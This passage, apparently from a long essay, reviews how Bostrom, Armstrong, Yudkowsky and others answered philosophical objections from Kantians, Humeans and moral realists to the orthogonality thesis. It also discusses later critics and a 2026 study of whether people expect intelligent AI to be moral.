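Fox names Kant but leaves out Kant's argument. Kant argued that reason forbids certain acts whatever a person wants, not that people who behave well for selfish reasons tend to become unselfish. A Kantian would say that the machine could recognise this without first asking whether doing so served its goal. Fox assumes that the machine would judge any change by its existing goal. Cannon raised a different doubt about Fox's reply. People and some existing computer programs have competing goals, and he asked whether a mind too inflexible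 to adjust its goals would count as superintelligent.

### Bostrom's note on Hume

Bostrom's 2012 paper answers the objection that some beliefs can motivate by themselves, giving three ways his thesis could survive if Hume was wrong. He even considers one of the strongest versions of the opposing view, that there are moral facts that would motivate anybody who fully understood them.

Bostrom leaves out who held this view and why. His note on the Humean theory lists "some recent attempts to defend" it, by Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu, but no attempts to attack it. More than half of the 22 entries in his reference list are by him or by other people writing about the future of AI. None are by Korsgaard, Nagel, McDowell, Williams or Hume.

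The list does include two books by Parfit, and Bostrom replies that the man in Parfit's example, who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, could still be intelligent. This is a fair answer, because Parfit was criticising the man's preferences, not his ability to plan.

"The Superintelligent Will" does not address Korsgaard's 1997 argument that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless some requirements apply to the ends themselves. If she is right, "instrumental rationality", the phrase Bostrom uses to explain what he means by intelligence, can't stand on its own as a form of rationality. Of the arguments the paper omits, hers bears most directly on his definition. Bostrom could have given a good reply, that a machine can be excellent at finding means whether or not it is required to take them.

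The omission is less serious than it looks, because anyone who follows up the note will soon find the opposing arguments. Sinhababu's article, for example, discusses Darwall's case of Roberta and the textile workers. Bostrom's list also contains David Chalmers' 2010 survey article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which compares a Humean view of what superintelligent machines might value with a Kantian one. A forum post, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, welcomed it as the first article on the singularity in a major philosophy journal, and said that people who wrote about the singularity would be pleased to have a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher to cite. Bostrom cites Chalmers' article in a note on instrumental goals, but does not mention the comparison between Hume and Kant.

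### Armstrong's two reasons

Armstrong was more open about what he left out. In *General purpose intelligence* he says that the orthogonality thesis is obviously related to arguments about moral realism, but that he will "not address the fertile and extensive literature on this subject", for two reasons.

The first reason is that philosophers disagree about both what moral realism means and whether it is true, and nobody can currently settle these disputes by observation. Armstrong considers his own question, what motives people could program into an AI, mainly empirical. This would be a good reason not to discuss moral realism if the answer to his question were the same whoever was right about morality. An engineer can design a bridge without deciding whether numbers exist, because the answer doesn't affect how much weight the bridge will hold. But if moral truths moved every sufficiently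 intelligent mind, there would be motives that nobody could give to a superintelligence. Armstrong needs to show that moral truths would not limit motives in this way, and he can't do so without discussing moral realism.

His other reason is that approaching the question through computing might help with the philosophical one, by showing which kinds of agent are open to moral arguments. This reason is better, because a realist should be able to say at what point the moral truth would start to affect a machine that is described in enough detail. Armstrong's Oracle is a useful example of such a machine, but he doesn't consider what a realist would say about it.

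Armstrong does cite some opponents: Kornai's use of Gewirth, Danaher's blog, and a 2008 paper in which Mark Waser argues that AIs starting under certain mild constraints would be drawn towards particular moral systems. But his account of Gewirth is too brief to be fair. He describes Gewirth's principle as one that all agents must follow and that "causes them to behave" accordingly. Gewirth defended a weaker conclusion, that an agent who rejects the principle contradicts herself, and Armstrong omits all six steps of the argument for it.

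*General purpose intelligence* has 15 references, including Hume, Gewirth and John Rawls. Armstrong cites Rawls only for the idea that some things are useful whatever one wants. Korsgaard, Nagel, McDowell and Williams are again missing.

### "Universalist moral internalism"

Yudkowsky's wiki article on the thesis, which describes research up to early 2017, gives more space to the philosophical question than Armstrong's paper does. It quotes Hume's passage about "is" and "ought" and discusses it at length. It also covers "thick" definitions of intelligence, under which an agent counts as intelligent only if its ends are reasonable. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that would surround a star to collect its energy), it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent. He is right, so the thesis can't be refuted by a definition of intelligence.

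He then separates two internalist views. The first, which he thinks most modern internalists hold, is that when I call something right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. The second is that whatever is right must motivate every being that understands it. He says he hasn't heard of a standard term for this view, so he calls it "universalist moral internalism". Only the second view contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

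His description of modern internalists isn't quite accurate. They say that a moral judgement comes with motivation, not that it describes the speaker's motives. A woman who says she ought to visit her aunt, for example, is talking about the visit. The other view was also more familiar than his new term suggests. Nagel had defined internalism in 1970 as the view that the truth of a moral claim guarantees a motive to act on it, and Mackie had found a very strong form of that view in Plato.

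Still, Yudkowsky was right about the thing that matters most here, which is that most forms of internalism leave the thesis alone. He also sets out what someone who believes in universalist moral internalism could say about a paperclip maximiser:

- The reasoning that makes it seem possible contains a hidden mistake.
- It isn't really intelligent.
- It doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict everything people will say about it.
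- It must have some defect that makes it less capable.
- It shows that nothing is right, since nothing would motivate every mind.
- It shows that universalist moral internalism is false.

This covers most of what philosophers have said in reply to amoralists, and a Kantian or a realist could find her own position in it. But Yudkowsky doesn't say which philosophers would choose which answer. He left only a note to himself to write a fuller section on internalism later. Near the end, he says that the thesis "directly contradicts" moral internalism, without the word "universalist", so a reader who started there would wrongly think it contradicts every kind of internalism.

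He also says he knows of nobody who has seriously studied the advanced arguments for orthogonality and still defends universalist moral internalism. This is hard to check because he names no one who ever defended that view.

*AGI Safety Literature Review*, published in 2018, gives philosophers even less space. It mentions Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions in a single sentence, treats it as support for the thesis, and doesn't mention that anyone has disputed it. This omission is unfortunate in a survey article, because newcomers to a field often start with one.

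| Text | Opponents it names | Their argument | The reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | None where he introduces the paperclip maximiser | Not given | None | Asserts one side |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | People who expect a good enough argument to persuade any mind | Given in a popular form | Minds are physical, so one could be built to resist | Answers the popular view |
| Fox and Shulman, 2010, with Fox's wiki article | Kant | Replaced by a change that people sometimes go through | A machine would protect its goals | Names Kant but misses his argument |
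| Bostrom, 2012 | Parfit | Given in outline | Three ways to do without Hume, and a narrow sense of "intelligence" | Answers the objection but cites one side |
| *General purpose intelligence*, 2013 | Kornai, Gewirth, Waser | Conclusions only | Direct arguments for the thesis | Openly sets the dispute aside |
| Yudkowsky's wiki article | "Some philosophers" | One version of internalism, without the reasons for it | A list of possible responses, with the full reply unwritten | Describes the options well but doesn't finish the answer |
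| *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018 | None on this point | Not given | None | Restates Hume |

### The complaint that the discussion was one-sided

Some of the complaints came from people who shared the worry about AI. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, found it "weird to give arguments in favor" without describing a plausible way the thesis could be false. The only alternative he found in the article was that every AI would inevitably end up with the same goal. He thought philosophers might take that idea seriously, but it didn't seem plausible to him.

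Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Armstrong worked, made a broader complaint in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported work on AI safety but thought the classic arguments for it had received too little scrutiny, given their influence on millions of dollars in funding and many people's careers.

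The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was much less friendly. In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), he calls ideas about the singularity "borderline pseudoscience". He was criticizing another essay by Yudkowsky, which begins with three people who find a pie at the same moment. One of them wants all of it, but Yudkowsky says that fairness means equal shares, and that this is a matter of logic. He argues that rightness in general is also a matter of logic, because no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies.

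Pigliucci agreed about the pie and the babies but thought Yudkowsky had "sneaked in" the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Logic needs premises, and Pigliucci thinks that in ethics they come from the biology and culture of social animals like us. One of his readers replied that Yudkowsky knew that evolution explains why people care about what is better and not about what produces more paperclips. On this reading, Yudkowsky denied only that evolution makes our values correct.

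Pigliucci's criticism of Yudkowsky doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, whichever of them was right. In the comments, Pigliucci asked what logical argument could convince AIs made of paperclips that turning the universe into paperclips would not improve it. On his own view there is presumably no such argument, because these AIs would not share our starting points, so he ought to accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

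The post also shows that Yudkowsky did engage with some philosophy. It discusses Plato's *Euthyphro* and G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, which holds that however we define "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit the definition are good. But these are about what makes something right, whereas the orthogonality thesis depends much more on whether knowing what is right would move a machine to do it. Nagel, McDowell and Korsgaard would have been useful on that question.

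### A popular belief as the target

The best defence of these writers is that they weren't trying to settle a dispute in moral philosophy. Bostrom chose a narrow meaning of "intelligence" so that Humeans, Kantians and realists could all accept his thesis. He and Armstrong were also writing against the popular belief that a sufficiently clever machine would naturally be good, and most people who hold that belief did not get it from Korsgaard's arguments.

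People still defend versions of the belief. Bayesian Investor's *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025) describes a debate in which the economist Scott Sumner said that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. His example was an AI built by Nazis, which he thought would have more empathy for Jews if its makers failed to align it with their values. According to Bayesian Investor, Sumner follows Richard Rorty rather than ordinary moral realism, and seems to think that moral claims can be true only relative to a society and its history. If so, a perfect refutation of moral realism would not change his mind about AI.

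Myers and Everett (2026) tested how common the belief is. They ran nine preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They report 3,895 participants in total, though their figures for the separate studies add up to 3,913. In the five main studies, British adults read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then rated the one they had read about on scales from 1 to 7.

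In one study, some participants read that experts had found an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, to be extremely intelligent. Others read that experts had found the AI or the man to have very low intelligence. The first group expected the AI or the man to be more moral. In another study, participants read that a breakthrough had suddenly made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent. They then rated both as more moral than before, and the change was larger for the AI.

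These results might only mean that people expect a clever machine to know more about right and wrong, which Bostrom would accept. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. After a sudden increase in this ability, participants rated Tom's moral knowledge about 2.4 points higher, and OmegaAI's rose by a similar amount. Ratings of moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI.

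People seem to infer good motives from intelligence, even when they have just been told that intelligence means skill at reaching any goal. It is a little surprising that they do this more readily for machines than for humans, because humans depend on one another's cooperation, which gives people at least some grounds for linking intelligence with good motives. Myers and Everett suggest that people may think morality is instinctive in humans but that a machine would have to work it out.

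The participants trusted the AI more when it was more intelligent, but in some of the studies they also thought it more dangerous, so they were not simply complacent. In other studies, its intelligence made no clear difference to how dangerous they thought it was. They may also have assumed that a company clever enough to build such an AI would train it to behave well. Myers and Everett doubt this explains much, because in some studies only the AI's intelligence changed.

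Participants' expectations of OmegaAI are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which, as Myers and Everett acknowledge, allows for a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour. Bostrom and Armstrong had good reason to warn people against inferring good behaviour from intelligence, but the thesis is a much stronger claim than that this inference is unsafe.

Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. This contradicted some philosophers as well as the public, so he owed those philosophers an answer, and he recognised this by trying to give one. He could have left philosophy out if he had only warned people not to trust a machine just because it is clever. Armstrong made nearly the same claim as Bostrom without discussing the philosophers who disagreed.

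### Engagement after 2018

Academic philosophers were slow to reply, although Danaher published his first criticism on his blog in April 2012, a month before the date of the journal issue containing Bostrom's paper. In 2015 Oxford University Press published a short piece on its blog, *What might superintelligences value?*, which presented the question as a dispute between followers of Hume and followers of Kant. Petersen's argument that a superintelligence might have to be ethical followed in a 2017 book. Müller and Cannon's article came nine years after Bostrom's, and Dung's defence of the thesis came three years after that. Alignment writers can fairly say that for most of the 2010s few specialists gave them anything to answer.

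Since then the two groups have argued with each other much more directly. Häggström admitted that one of his replies was circular if a strong form of moral realism is true. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes Bostrom's sentence about overriding desires and tries to rebut it. Dung sets out the arguments of Railton and of Müller and Cannon, and answers each of them. He also says that most of his case rebuts objections rather than showing that the thesis is true.

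In the forum thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a poster shared a philosophical paper on the question with people who worry about AI and asked for their criticism. One of them wondered whether the authors believed that the laws of physics "naturally point to things being good and bad". Some moral realists think that moral facts are natural facts of some kind. But many others, including Parfit, think that physics has no bearing on what is good and that people find it out by reasoning. Someone who knows only the first kind of realist will underestimate how hard moral realism is to dismiss.

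Myers and Everett mention more opponents than Bostrom or Armstrong did, including Socrates, Kant, Nagel and Shafer-Landau, and they say that their results don't depend on whether the thesis is true. They are less careful with the details. They connect Waser's proposal with Gewirth's principle, although Armstrong had presented these as separate arguments by different people. They also cite Hume and a 1964 article by Max Black for the claim that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is", even though Black argued that it can. In his example, Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, and the only way to do it is to move the queen, so Fischer should move the queen. This wouldn't worry Bostrom, since the conclusion depends on what Fischer wants.

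The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a great deal about AI risk, has been more explicit about his assumptions. In his work of 2025 and 2026, he separates the claim that reality is not fundamentally good, which most atheists would accept, from moral anti-realism, which many atheists reject. This lets a reader who disagrees with him see which claim to dispute. The orthogonality thesis requires neither claim, and even a theist could accept it if she thought that God allows very intelligent beings to be wicked.
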